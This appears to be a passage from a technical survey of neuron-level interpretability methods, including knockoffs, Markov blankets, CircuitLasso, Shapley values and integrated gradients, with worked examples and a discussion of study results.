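Knittel and Pfister then ranked the sources of neurons in each model's middle layer by one factor at a time. Weight alignment alone was almost as good as the full score in three of the four GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium and Qwen, adding variance visibly helped, especially when they kept few sources. Variance alone was markedly worse in every model.

So most of the information about which sources matter to a particular target comes from the weights. Knittel and Pfister suggest that the variance of a source's activation matters more in models where this variance differs more between sources. If all sources vary about equally, multiplying by the variance hardly changes the ranking.

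#### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

These tests show that the selected sources are enough to reproduce the target, but not that the target needs them. Suppose two sources have the same weight and always have the same activation. Keeping either one and replacing the other with its average gives a correlation of exactly 1, so a good result for one doesn't rule out an equally good result for the other. The percentages are upper bounds because a better selection might need fewer sources.

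The score covers only direct effects, so it suits the edges of a dependency graph but can't be used to find everything that influences the target. Knittel and Pfister also note that perplexity, as an average, could hide damage to particular abilities, and that larger models might be less sparse.

### Conditioning on the other neurons

The other way to improve on correlation is to check whether a source's activation provides information about the target beyond what the activations of all the other sources provide. Candès and colleagues call a source null if it does not. The target's Markov blanket is the smallest set of sources whose activations contain all the information that the sources together provide about the target.

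*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) applies this idea to neurons in image classifiers, to find out whether a network can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, the neurons it selected in the classifier Inception-v3 separated pictures of a single goldfish from pictures of a shoal, although the network labelled both "goldfish".

The method is defined by an objective for one layer at a time. Let Z_l be the activations of layer l. Starting from the output neuron for a class, the objective selects in each layer the set of neurons S_l with the most information about the set selected in the layer above:

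S_l = the set S that maximises I(Z_l restricted to S; Z_l₊₁ restricted to S_l₊₁)

subject to a limit on the complexity of S. Because the objective scores the set as a whole, it can recognise two sources that are informative only together, and it gains nothing from a source that repeats what another already provides. One could just as well start from a hidden neuron.

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The Markov blanket would be an ideal set, because it contains all the information that the layer has about the set above it and no unnecessary neurons. One could find the output neuron's blanket in the last hidden layer, then that set's blanket in the layer below, and so on. But this is also NP-hard, and estimating the joint distribution of a whole set of neurons would take an impractical amount of data.

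Vu and colleagues therefore take a shortcut and test each layer directly against the output. They prove that the output's own Markov blanket in layer l is always part of S_l, the set that the layer-by-layer procedure would find. The selected neurons in each layer determine those in the next, up to the output, so S_l determines the output. If the smallest set that does so is unique, it must lie inside S_l.

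The shortcut identifies important neurons in each layer but not the edges between them, which a dependency graph needs. To get those edges, one would have to repeat the test with each hidden neuron as the target.

#### Knockoffs

To estimate the Markov blanket, Vu and colleagues use model-X knockoffs, a method that Candès and colleagues developed for problems such as finding disease genes among hundreds of thousands of candidates. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a source that keeps its statistical relationships with the other sources but has no connection of its own to the target. The procedure has four steps:

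1. It generates a knockoff for each source without looking at the target. Swapping any sources with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all sources and knockoffs unchanged.
2. It measures the importance of every source and every knockoff together, for example by fitting a regression to all of them and taking the absolute values of the coefficients.
3. It subtracts the importance of each knockoff from that of its source. The difference is W.
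4. It selects the sources for which W is at least a threshold τ.

A null source is no better than its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of null sources with W above some value t should therefore be about the same as the number with W below −t, and counting all sources below −t gives a cautious estimate of the false selections above t. The threshold τ is the smallest t for which

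(1 + number of sources with W ≤ −t) / (number of sources with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the acceptable false discovery rate, the expected share of null sources among those selected. For example, if 50 sources have a W of at least 0.3 and 4 have a W of −0.3 or less, the ratio is 5/50, so 0.3 is an acceptable threshold for q = 10%.

The numerator is at least 1, so at this level the method selects either ten or more sources or none. It could not produce a graph where each neuron has two or three incoming edges.

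#### What the guarantee covers

Vu and colleagues guarantee a precision of 1 − q for the output's Markov blanket and prove that this guarantee carries over to the larger set S_l. Any neuron outside S_l is also outside the blanket, so the share of false selections is no larger when measured against S_l. The guarantee covers only precision, so the selection can miss any number of neurons that belong in S_l.

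Vu and colleagues set the precision between 0.9 and 0.98 for LeNet, a small network that recognises digits, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for a VGG network trained on small colour photographs. At the lowest setting, up to 60% of the selected neurons could be false discoveries on average. Since the knockoffs are random, the selection changes from run to run. They ran the procedure 50 times to stabilise the results, but the guarantee applies to a single run.

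The proof also assumes that one knows the exact joint distribution of the sources, but for neurons one has to estimate it from recorded activations. Vu and colleagues rely here on experiments by Candès and colleagues, in which the false discovery rate stayed within the 10% target even with a very poor estimate of the covariances, although the method lost about a fifth of its power to find relevant variables. Those experiments used simulated Gaussian variables, and other experiments used real genetic data. ReLU neurons could be a harder case because they are exactly 0 on many inputs.

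The definition also suits neural networks poorly. In a densely connected layer, almost no weight is exactly zero, so the target depends at least slightly on almost every source. If the sources vary freely enough, nearly all of them belong to the Markov blanket, and almost any selection has high precision. The guarantee is then weak evidence that the selected sources are the important ones. Whether a source passes the threshold depends on the size of its effect and the number of inputs.

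#### Why copies defeat the method

The opposite can happen if sources are predictable from one another. In the running example, *c* always equals *a*, so neither adds information about *t* when the other and *b* are available. Both are therefore null, and only *b* counts as relevant. The proof of the shortcut no longer applies here either, because {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} each determine *t*, so there is no unique Markov blanket.

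| Score | *t*: *a*, *b*, *c* | *u*: *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.311, 0.311, 0.311 | 0.311, 0.311, 0.311 |
| Squared weight × variance | 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| Information given the other two sources (bits) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |

The knockoffs show the same thing. The knockoff of *a* must have the same joint distribution with *b* and *c* as *a* does. Because *a* equals *c* on every input, its knockoff must also equal *c*, and therefore *a*. The difference W is then always 0, and the method never selects *a*. One common way of generating knockoffs gives every source the same correlation with its knockoff. In that version, the single pair of copies forces every knockoff to be identical to its source, so the method can't find *b* either.

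Candès and colleagues regard exact relationships as rare special cases that the slightest noise would remove. If *c* differed from *a* on a random 1% of inputs, *a* would be relevant and *c* would be null, as they should be. But *a* would add only 0.04 bits of information beyond what *b* and *c* provide, compared with 0.5 bits for *b*, so the method could easily miss *a* without very many inputs.

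Near-copies may be common in transformers. In the smallest GPT-2, the 3,072 neurons of a feedforward block all receive the same 768 numbers, so the pre-activations of 768 suitably chosen neurons determine the rest. The activation function makes the relationship less exact, but the neurons still share most of their information.

For their genetic data, Candès and colleagues grouped highly correlated variables into clusters and tested one representative of each. Doing the same with neurons would put *a* and *c* into a single node. The edge from that node to *t* would be correct, but the graph would no longer show which of the two neurons is connected to *t*.

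### Successors to NeuCEPT

Statisticians are still developing both tools. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to find Markov blankets in general data. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses knockoffs to select a network's input variables. Neither method scores how relevant one hidden neuron is to another.

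*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs inside a language model, Pythia-70M. The sources were the 512 most active learned features in one layer, and the response was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features. The method limits false selections but not omissions, so this result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. An important feature could fail the test if it has a close duplicate. Because the response was the human label rather than something the model computed, a selected feature is informative about sentiment whether or not the model uses it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance.

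*IBCircuit* (2026) extends the use of mutual information to finding a whole circuit at once. It rewards a circuit for information about the model's output and penalises it for information taken from the rest of the network. This mutual information is also intractable to compute directly.

The closest successor for drawing graphs is CircuitLasso, by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It fits a linear regression that predicts each component's activation from those of all earlier components. The components can be neurons, attention heads or learned features. If X contains the recorded activations, the method finds the matrix of coefficients A that minimises

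‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where the second term is λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the remaining ones are the edges. The method allows edges only from earlier to later components. Since all the earlier components are in the regression together, a source gets a coefficient only for what it adds to the others. Like NeuCEPT, the method requires no silencing and no backward passes.

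An exact copy affects the lasso differently from how it affects knockoffs. Without the penalty, the best linear prediction of *t* from *a* and *b* is 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. If *c*, a copy of *a*, is also available, the regression can split *a*'s coefficient of 0.5 between *a* and *c* in any proportion, and the penalty is the same for every split. The signal therefore stays in the graph, but its edge may start from the wrong neuron. For *u*, the coefficients of *a* and *b* are also both 0.5, so they, like correlations, don't distinguish *t* from *u*.

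Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. On average, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 missing or extra edges. Edge attribution patching, the gradient method of Syed and colleagues, averaged 3.61, and a version with integrated gradients averaged 2.98. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, about a third as long as the integrated-gradients version. About 81% of its errors were missing edges. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long.

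The amount of computation saved depends on the number of components, because the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of that number. Scoring millions of pairs of neurons with the regression would take far more computation than with the variance-based score, which needs one multiplication per pair once the dot products are available.

Yin and colleagues describe the linear model as a substitute for the network's real computation and warn against treating its coefficients as exact causal effects. In GPT-2, the linear model connected a feature for "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 to one for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call this a spurious correlation, which probably arises because the two often occur in the same sentence. A direct edge between two neurons can be checked quickly by computing the dot product ⟨w, uₛ⟩ from their weights. If it is close to zero, the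 coefficient reflects a correlation rather than a direct connection.

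## Shapley scores, which average a neuron's contribution over all groups

On the input *a* = *b* = 1, silencing *a* or *b* changes *t* only when the other source is already silent. A source's Shapley score accounts for this by averaging how much the source adds to the target across every possible group of other sources.

### The game, and the example in full

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. A cooperative game consists of players and a payoff for every group of players. Here the players are the n source neurons. To find the payoff V(S) of a group S, one leaves the sources in S at their actual activations, sets all the others to their reference values and reruns the later computation. V(S) is the target's activation in this run minus its activation with every source at the reference. The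 score of source i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The part in square brackets is what i adds to the group. The weights make more sense if the sources join one at a time in a random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! have exactly the members of S before i. The score is therefore the average amount that i adds when it joins, over all orders.

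The three sources in the running example can join in six orders. With a reference of zero, they add these amounts:

| Order | Added to *t* by *a*, *b*, *c* | Added to *u* by *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
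| Average | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Whichever of *a* and *b* joins first fully activates *t*, and the other adds nothing. Since *u* needs both, the second to join adds all of *u*'s activation. Each source scores 1/2 for both targets, so neither target is left without sources and neither total exceeds 1. An interaction index is needed to show that *t* needs only one source and *u* needs two, because the scores are the same for both targets.

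Shapley scores can also explain why a target is inactive. The target max(0, *b* − *a*) is 0 on this input. If *b* joins first, it raises the target by 1, and *a* then lowers it back to 0. If *a* joins first, neither changes the target. Averaged over both orders, *b* scores 1/2 and *a* scores −1/2, which correctly shows that *b* supports the target and *a* inhibits it.

### What the axioms require of neurons

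Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties, and *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) restates the theorem for models. For neurons, the properties are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of all the sources together. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two sources that add the same amount to every group have the same score.
- Null player: a source that adds nothing to any group scores zero.
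- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each source's score is the sum of its two scores.

The proof starts with a game whose payoff is 1 for any group containing all members of some set T, and 0 for every other group. Sources outside T add nothing, so they score 0. Those in T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its scores. For example, the payoff of *u* is the game for the set {*a*, *b*}, which gives 1/2 to each source. The payoff of *t* is the game for {*a*} plus the game for {*b*} minus the game for {*a*, *b*}, so each source scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

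The symmetry axiom has the most noticeable effect in this example. The weight from *a* to *t* is twice the weight from *b* to *t*, but both sources add the same amount to every group, so they must have equal scores. Each source in the game is either fully present or fully absent, so the scores don't reflect activations in between. This is reasonable for neurons that are usually either off or strongly on, but less so for neurons whose activations vary smoothly.

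Additivity makes it easy to combine scores from different inputs, because the score for an average payoff is the average of the scores for each payoff. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that cannot share patient data, which could each compute scores for the same model on their own patients and then add the scores together. Additivity does not help with the activation function, because *t* is not a sum of separately clipped terms, even though its pre-activation is a sum of separate terms.

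The Banzhaf value, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as an alternative to the Shapley value, drops the axiom that scores must add up to the total. It weights all groups equally instead of averaging over orders. Here, where only two sources matter, it also gives 1/2 to each.

### Why integrated gradients divide *t* differently

Integrated gradients are complete too, yet they give *a* a score of 2/3 for *t* and *b* a score of 1/3. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain the difference geometrically. The possible activations of *a* and *b* form a square, with the reference (0, 0) at one corner and the actual activations (1, 1) at the opposite one. Shapley scores average over routes along the edges, because each source goes from absent to present in a single step. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal, scaling both sources up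 together. At the corners, *a* and *b* have the same effect on *t*, but at (1/4, 1/4) on the diagonal, *a* has contributed 1/2 to *t* and *b* only 1/4.

Integrated gradients are a Shapley value whose players are infinitely small pieces of the sources. Suppose each source is cut into m pieces that each raise its activation by 1/m of the total distance, and the pieces join in random order. With one piece per source, *a* scores 1/2. With three, it scores 0.65. As m increases, nearly all orders stay close to the diagonal, and the score approaches 2/3. Robert Aumann and Shapley worked out this limit in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, so integrated gradients are also known as the Aumann-Shapley value.

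Sundararajan and Najmi also identify the axioms that separate Shapley scores from integrated gradients. Both methods satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry, and neither depends on the units or zero point of a source. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these shared axioms and proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the activations when the target depends only on the sum of its sources and the reference is zero. The Shapley method is the only one that satisfies the shared axioms and demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a source's activation never lowers the target, it never lowers that source's score either.

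Their example is the cube of x₁ + x₂, which is 216 when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients give scores of 180 and 36, which keep the 5:1 ratio of the activations, while Shapley scores are 170 and 46. A neuron directly above its sources also depends only on the sum of their weighted activations. Someone who thinks *a* should get a larger share of *t* than *b* because *a* has the larger weight is asking for proportionality.

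Shapley values and integrated gradients are equal if the target is multilinear in its sources, meaning it is a sum of products in which no source is multiplied by itself. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses this to replace Shapley values, which take a lot of computation, with integrated gradients.

Neither equivalence holds if one computes Shapley scores layer by layer and multiplies them along the way, as Deep SHAP does. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with x₁x₂x₃, where all three inputs are 1. If the network first computes x₁x₂, then x₃ scores 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, although all three play the same role in the product. In a dependency graph, each edge's score is still correct, because x₁x₂ is a node of its own. But multiplying the scores along a path does not give the Shapley score of the neuron where the path starts.

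### Estimating the scores

The exact formula requires the payoff of all 2ⁿ groups of n players. For the 3,072 neurons in one feedforward block of the smallest GPT-2, the number of groups has 925 digits. The calculation is easy with very few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes exact scores for a game with three players, which are the queries, keys and values of an attention head. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Each player takes its activations from one of two prompts, so there are only eight groups.

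In larger games, researchers usually draw random orders and average what each source adds. Each order requires computing about n payoffs and gives one measurement for every source. Within an order, every payoff between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the amounts always add up to the total. *MeClear* (2026), a study of memory in language model agents, gives this proof. The estimates are therefore complete even after a single order, when they may be quite wrong. After one order, for example, either *a* or *b* would have all of *t*. So although completeness is a good check on the number of steps for integrated gradients, it is not a good check on the number of orders here.

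The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation of the amounts a source adds, divided by the square root of the number of orders. Since *a* adds 0 or 1 to *t* equally often, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. Estimates of large scores soon become accurate enough to use, but ranking thousands of sources with tiny scores can take far more orders.

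KernelSHAP draws groups instead of orders. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain, the Shapley scores are also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. They minimise

Σ k(S) · [V(S) − Σ φᵢ over i in S]²

with weights

k(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. In other words, they are the best approximation of the game by a simple sum, with the most weight on very small and very large groups. Fitting the sum to a sample of groups gives approximate scores. According to *OperatorSHAP* (2026), newer estimators combine regression with random sampling. Another method, FastSHAP, trains a network to output all the scores for an input in one pass, which is worthwhile only if one needs scores for many inputs.

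Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation in two other ways. They start from the whole network and silence neurons one after another in a random order. Once the network's performance falls below a threshold, they stop and count the remaining neurons' contributions in that order as zero. They also keep a confidence interval for every neuron. To find the top 100 neurons, for example, they continue sampling only those whose interval still contains the 100th largest estimate, until none are left. On SqueezeNet, an image network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the ranking correlated at 0.988 with that from ordinary sampling. Stopping early within each order reduced the computation roughly another tenfold. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same interval method to find neurons that matter for earlier tasks.

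### A formula for one ReLU neuron

If the target is a single ReLU neuron and the sources feed it directly, there is no need to sample. Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula. Let yₖ = wₖxₖ be the term that source k contributes to the pre-activation, and β the bias. Then

φₖ ≈ Φ((μ + β)/σ) · (yₖ + β/n)

μ = ½ Σ yₖ

σ² = ⅙ Σ yₖ² + (1/12)(Σ yₖ)²

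One can read μ and σ² as the mean and variance of the weighted sum for a random group, formed by drawing a number p between 0 and 1 and including each source with probability p. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the first factor estimates how often such a group activates the neuron.

In Li and Cui's example, three sources contribute −1, 4 and −3, and the bias is −1. The neuron is inactive, with a pre-activation of −1, but it would be active with the second source alone or with only the first two. The exact scores are −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6. The formula's scores of −0.42, 1.16 and −1.05 are fairly close but add up to −0.32 instead of 0. The formula is less accurate on *u*. With *a* and *b* as the only players, it gives each 1/4 instead of 1/2. If *c* is also a player, it gets −1/6 despite its weight of zero, because the formula assigns every source an equal part of the bias. Both errors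 should shrink in a layer with thousands of sources, because the normal approximation is better and each part of the bias is tiny.

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores removes Φ and gives each source the share (yₖ + β/n)/(Σ yₖ + β). This is relevance propagation with a third treatment of the bias, which is split equally among the sources instead of keeping its own share or being dropped. Li and Cui pass relevance down a whole network this way, but call the result a crude approximation in deep networks. The method relies on neurons being independent, so it can send relevance through two neurons in successive layers that are never active together.

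If the target's activation function never decreases, a source with a larger term yₖ adds at least as much to any group as a source with a smaller one, so its Shapley score is at least as large. Shapley scores can create ties, as they do between *a* and *b* for *t*, but they can't reverse the order of the signed terms. The terms are therefore enough to rank the direct sources of one ReLU neuron on a single input, as with gradients and integrated gradients.

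### Approximations that use gradients

Gradient SHAP estimates a Shapley value from gradients at random points. For each sample, it draws a reference x′ from a set of examples and a number α between 0 and 1, and computes

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

The score is the average over many samples. With a single reference, this is integrated gradients with random points instead of evenly spaced ones, so the scores for *t* approach 2/3 and 1/3. Despite its name, Gradient SHAP therefore estimates the Aumann-Shapley value, averaged over references, rather than the Shapley value, which treats each source as wholly present or absent. Its scores are complete only on average.

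Shapley methods usually score a network's inputs, but they can also score the neurons of a hidden layer by treating them as inputs to the layers above. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) does this for language models, using Gradient SHAP and five related scores to measure contributions to the model's output.

Two older scores come from Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. They wanted to find the neurons that matter for a network's response to one image, and considered only groups within a layer. Because even these are far too numerous, they tried two approximations:

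- NeuronMCT, for "marginal contribution Taylor", is the absolute value of activation times gradient. It approximates the effect of silencing one neuron with all the others present, which is only one of the many terms in a Shapley value.
- NeuronIntGrad is integrated gradients with a reference of zero and 50 steps. As printed, its formula scales only one neuron at a time. That variant is not complete, although Khakzar and colleagues rely on completeness to compare neurons in different layers.

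They scored neurons against a single output, but note that this output could itself be a hidden neuron in a larger network.

Khakzar and colleagues' strongest evidence concerned an alternative, pruning, which looks for a small set of neurons that preserves the response. Silencing some neurons can activate others that were at zero on the original image. When the researchers pruned VGG16 to 10% of its neurons with a procedure designed to exploit this, about 69% of the remaining neurons had originally been inactive. The pruned network preserved the response through a computation the original network had not used. NeuronMCT, NeuronIntGrad and exact Shapley values with a reference of zero all give inactive neurons a score of 0, so these methods can't select them. Researchers studying language models have since moved to other gradient scores, including RelP, which Arora and colleagues used for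 their circuits.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to compute Shapley scores for all the neurons of a large image network. They treated the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 as the players and the accuracy of the whole network as the payoff. They silenced a filter by setting its output to its average over a set of images.

Silencing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley scores lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and silencing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Silencing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou then used accuracy on one class as the payoff, after excluding the filters most important to the network in general. One of the filters critical for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. In these tests, Shapley scores were better at finding critical filters than the size of a filter's weights, the strength of its response or the effect of silencing it alone. The comparison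 with silencing one filter alone is the most informative, because that method also intervenes on the real network. Unlike Shapley scores, it misses filters that others can replace.

The payoff can also be a measure other than accuracy. In a network that predicts gender from faces, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters with negative scores on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour. Silencing these filters raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with little loss on the original data. Such results show that the scores identify filters that jointly matter for a behaviour. However, the scores don't show which filters depend on which, because the payoff is a property of the whole network.

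### When the payoff is a hidden activation

To score edges, one replaces accuracy with the target neuron's activation. The axioms and formula stay the same, but much of the practical advice changes.

Payoffs can take very little computation. For direct effects, they require only the terms of the sources in S, the bias and the activation function, with no rerun of the network, as with silencing a single source. For total effects, the same random orders and reruns can be used for every target in a layer.

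Stopping early within an order is less safe for a hidden neuron than for a classifier. Once most of a classifier's neurons are silent, it stays useless as more are silenced, but a hidden neuron can become active once the neurons inhibiting it are silent. Payoffs close to zero halfway through an order therefore don't guarantee that the later ones will be close to zero.

The choice of players also matters more. Ghorbani and Zou object to games within one layer because these ignore interactions between layers. But including several layers mixes direct and total effects. Take the earlier example in which B raises O directly but lowers it through A, and suppose B is 1. If B joins first, while A is silent, it adds its direct effect of 3, and A then adds −2. If A joins first, it adds nothing because it has no input yet, and B then adds its total effect of 1. B's score averages these to 2, halfway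 between its direct and total effects, even though every neuron here is linear. A dependency graph needs either the direct or the total effect, so it is better to use only sources that do not feed each other, or to hold the neurons in between fixed. For a model's inputs, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead splits each score into a direct and an indirect part.

### Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis

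Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA) dates from 2004 and comes from neuroscience, where researchers study a brain region by observing what happens without it. MSA silences many combinations of units and estimates their Shapley scores from random orders of the units. It can also score connections. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applied it to all the neurons and connections of a small network. Scoring connections is attractive for a dependency graph because silencing one connection leaves the source neuron's other effects in place.

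*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) turned MSA into a general tool. Its main addition is the Shapley Mode, which has one score for every element of an output instead of a single number. In a network that generates faces, for example, each of the 1,987 filters has a score for every pixel. The calculation doesn't require the elements to be pixels, so they could instead be the activations of a hidden layer. A source's Shapley Mode would then contain its scores for all the targets in that layer.

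They applied the method to units of very different sizes. The smallest were single neurons in networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 5 to 200 neurons in one hidden layer. In a network of about 50 neurons, a neuron's score correlated strongly with the average size of its weights when training penalised large weights, but hardly at all without that penalty. Ranking by weights alone, the simplest option for a dependency graph, may therefore work in some networks and fail in others with the same architecture.

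The largest units were the experts of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, and the model selects two of them for each token. The game therefore has 256 players, each a whole feedforward block with thousands of neurons. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders, giving up to 256,000 different groups, and measured performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Even with a compressed version of the model, this took almost nine days on one A100 graphics processor.

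One expert in the first layer was important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues also tested the arithmetic scores on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, where the full model was right about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The scores therefore carried over to new problems, although these results again concern the model's output. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores cannot reveal redundancy or other dependencies between units.

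The closest existing example of node-to-node scoring comes from models of the brain. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, simulated the activity of 219 regions of the human cortex. For each target region in turn, they silenced combinations of the other regions by cutting their connections and computed how much each one contributed to the target's activity over time.

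The analysis used 1,000 random orders per target. Increasing this to 10,000 produced almost identical scores, with a correlation of 1.0. Repeating the analysis ten times took about 480 million silencings for a single model. At that rate, scoring a layer of several thousand neurons would be impractical if every target needed its own runs, but targets in a feedforward network can share runs.

Fakhar and colleagues also had to reduce each contribution over time to one number. The average was mostly noise, so they used the variance, which measures how strongly a source modulates its target. They warn that variance could be a poor measure in networks with inhibitory connections, such as artificial ones. The same choice arises when summarizing scores over inputs instead of time, because positive and negative scores can cancel in an average.

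### Whether the axioms fit the question

A uniqueness theorem is a good reason to use a score only if the axioms describe what one wants. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that the Shapley axioms describe what people want from an explanation. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Additivity has obvious appeal when a model is a sum, because without it one could divide the total equally among all sources that are not null players, however large their terms. But when a model is a product, Shapley scores do divide the total equally. If the target is x₁x₂ with a reference of zero, each source scores half the product, whether the activations are 2 and 3 or 100 and 0.06.

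*Feature Importance* (2023) raises a related objection, that it is unclear what a Shapley value of 7.2 means or why importance should depend on all possible submodels. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly argues that a Shapley value corresponds to no tangible property, such as a percentage of explained variance.

For neurons, the score is in the units of the target's activation and equals the average rise in that activation when the source joins a random group. Splitting a product equally between its factors is also right by the method's own standard, since removing either factor removes the whole product. But as with integrated gradients, the score need not match the effect of any single intervention. Silencing *a* changes *t* by 0 or 1, depending on *b*, although its score is 1/2.

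Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. In their example, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Most people would name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation is necessary. Shapley scores fit this judgment better than one might expect, giving 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. However, a score of 2/3 does not show that the temperature is necessary.

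A more radical criticism uses a definition from logic, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. It argues that even if Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, such scores would still mislead people.

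The target max(0, *b* − *a*) illustrates this dispute. When *a* = *b* = 1, the value of *a* alone guarantees that the target is 0, so *b* is irrelevant, yet *b* scores 1/2. This would mislead someone who reads the score as "needed for this result". In a dependency graph, though, the score is correct because *b* pushes the target up and *a* cancels that effect, and a graph without *b* would not show what *a* is inhibiting.

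### Combinations that no input produces

Most groups in the game put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. In the running example, *c* always equals *a*, but half of all groups contain exactly one of the two. In a real layer, a typical group silences a large random subset of the neurons. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the analogy with game theory fails here because an explanation should ignore some groups of features, whereas any group of people could work together.

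Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment that showed this problem in practice. Other researchers built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on artificial combinations. KernelSHAP's explanations depend on those combinations, so they made the models look fair.

One solution is the variant mentioned earlier, in which the values of the absent sources depend on the present ones. The payoff of a group is then the target's average over all inputs that match the group's activations. For *t*, the average over the four inputs is 3/4, and knowing that any one source is 1 raises it to 1. The first source to join therefore adds 1/4 and later sources add nothing, so *a*, *b* and *c* each score 1/12. The source with a weight of zero now has the same score as the other two. Leaving *c* out of the game changes the scores of *a* and *b* to 1/8, although the network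 is the same. Like correlations, these scores measure how much information a source gives about the target, not its causal effect on the target.

Janzing and colleagues defend the unnatural combinations. They argue that a function's inputs cause its output, however those inputs are related in the world. Measuring one input's effect therefore means changing it while holding the others fixed, which deliberately breaks correlations. They recommend drawing absent inputs from their ordinary joint distribution, without adjusting them to the present ones. Under this rule, a source that the function ignores always scores zero.

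The argument is particularly strong for direct edges between neurons, because the target neuron's activation is a known function of its sources and is well defined even for unusual combinations of them. The argument is weaker when several layers lie between source and target. Those layers were trained on activations that occur in practice, and their response to a layer with half its neurons silenced may bear little relation to how they process a real input. An average over all groups includes many such responses, while silencing one neuron at a time keeps the network much closer to normal operation.

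## Which reference value and which inputs to use

Silencing, integrated gradients and Shapley scores all compare a source's actual activation with a reference value that stands for its absence. A source can have a strong edge to a target under one reference value and none under another. The choice of inputs matters just as much, because a source can be essential to a target on some inputs and irrelevant on others.

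### Four common references

Each of the usual references suits a different question:

| Reference value | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Zero | How much does the source's activity contribute to the target? |
| The source's average over a dataset | How much does the target change because the source differs from its usual activation? |
| The source's activation on a randomly drawn input | How much does it matter that the source has its activation for this input and not for some other? |
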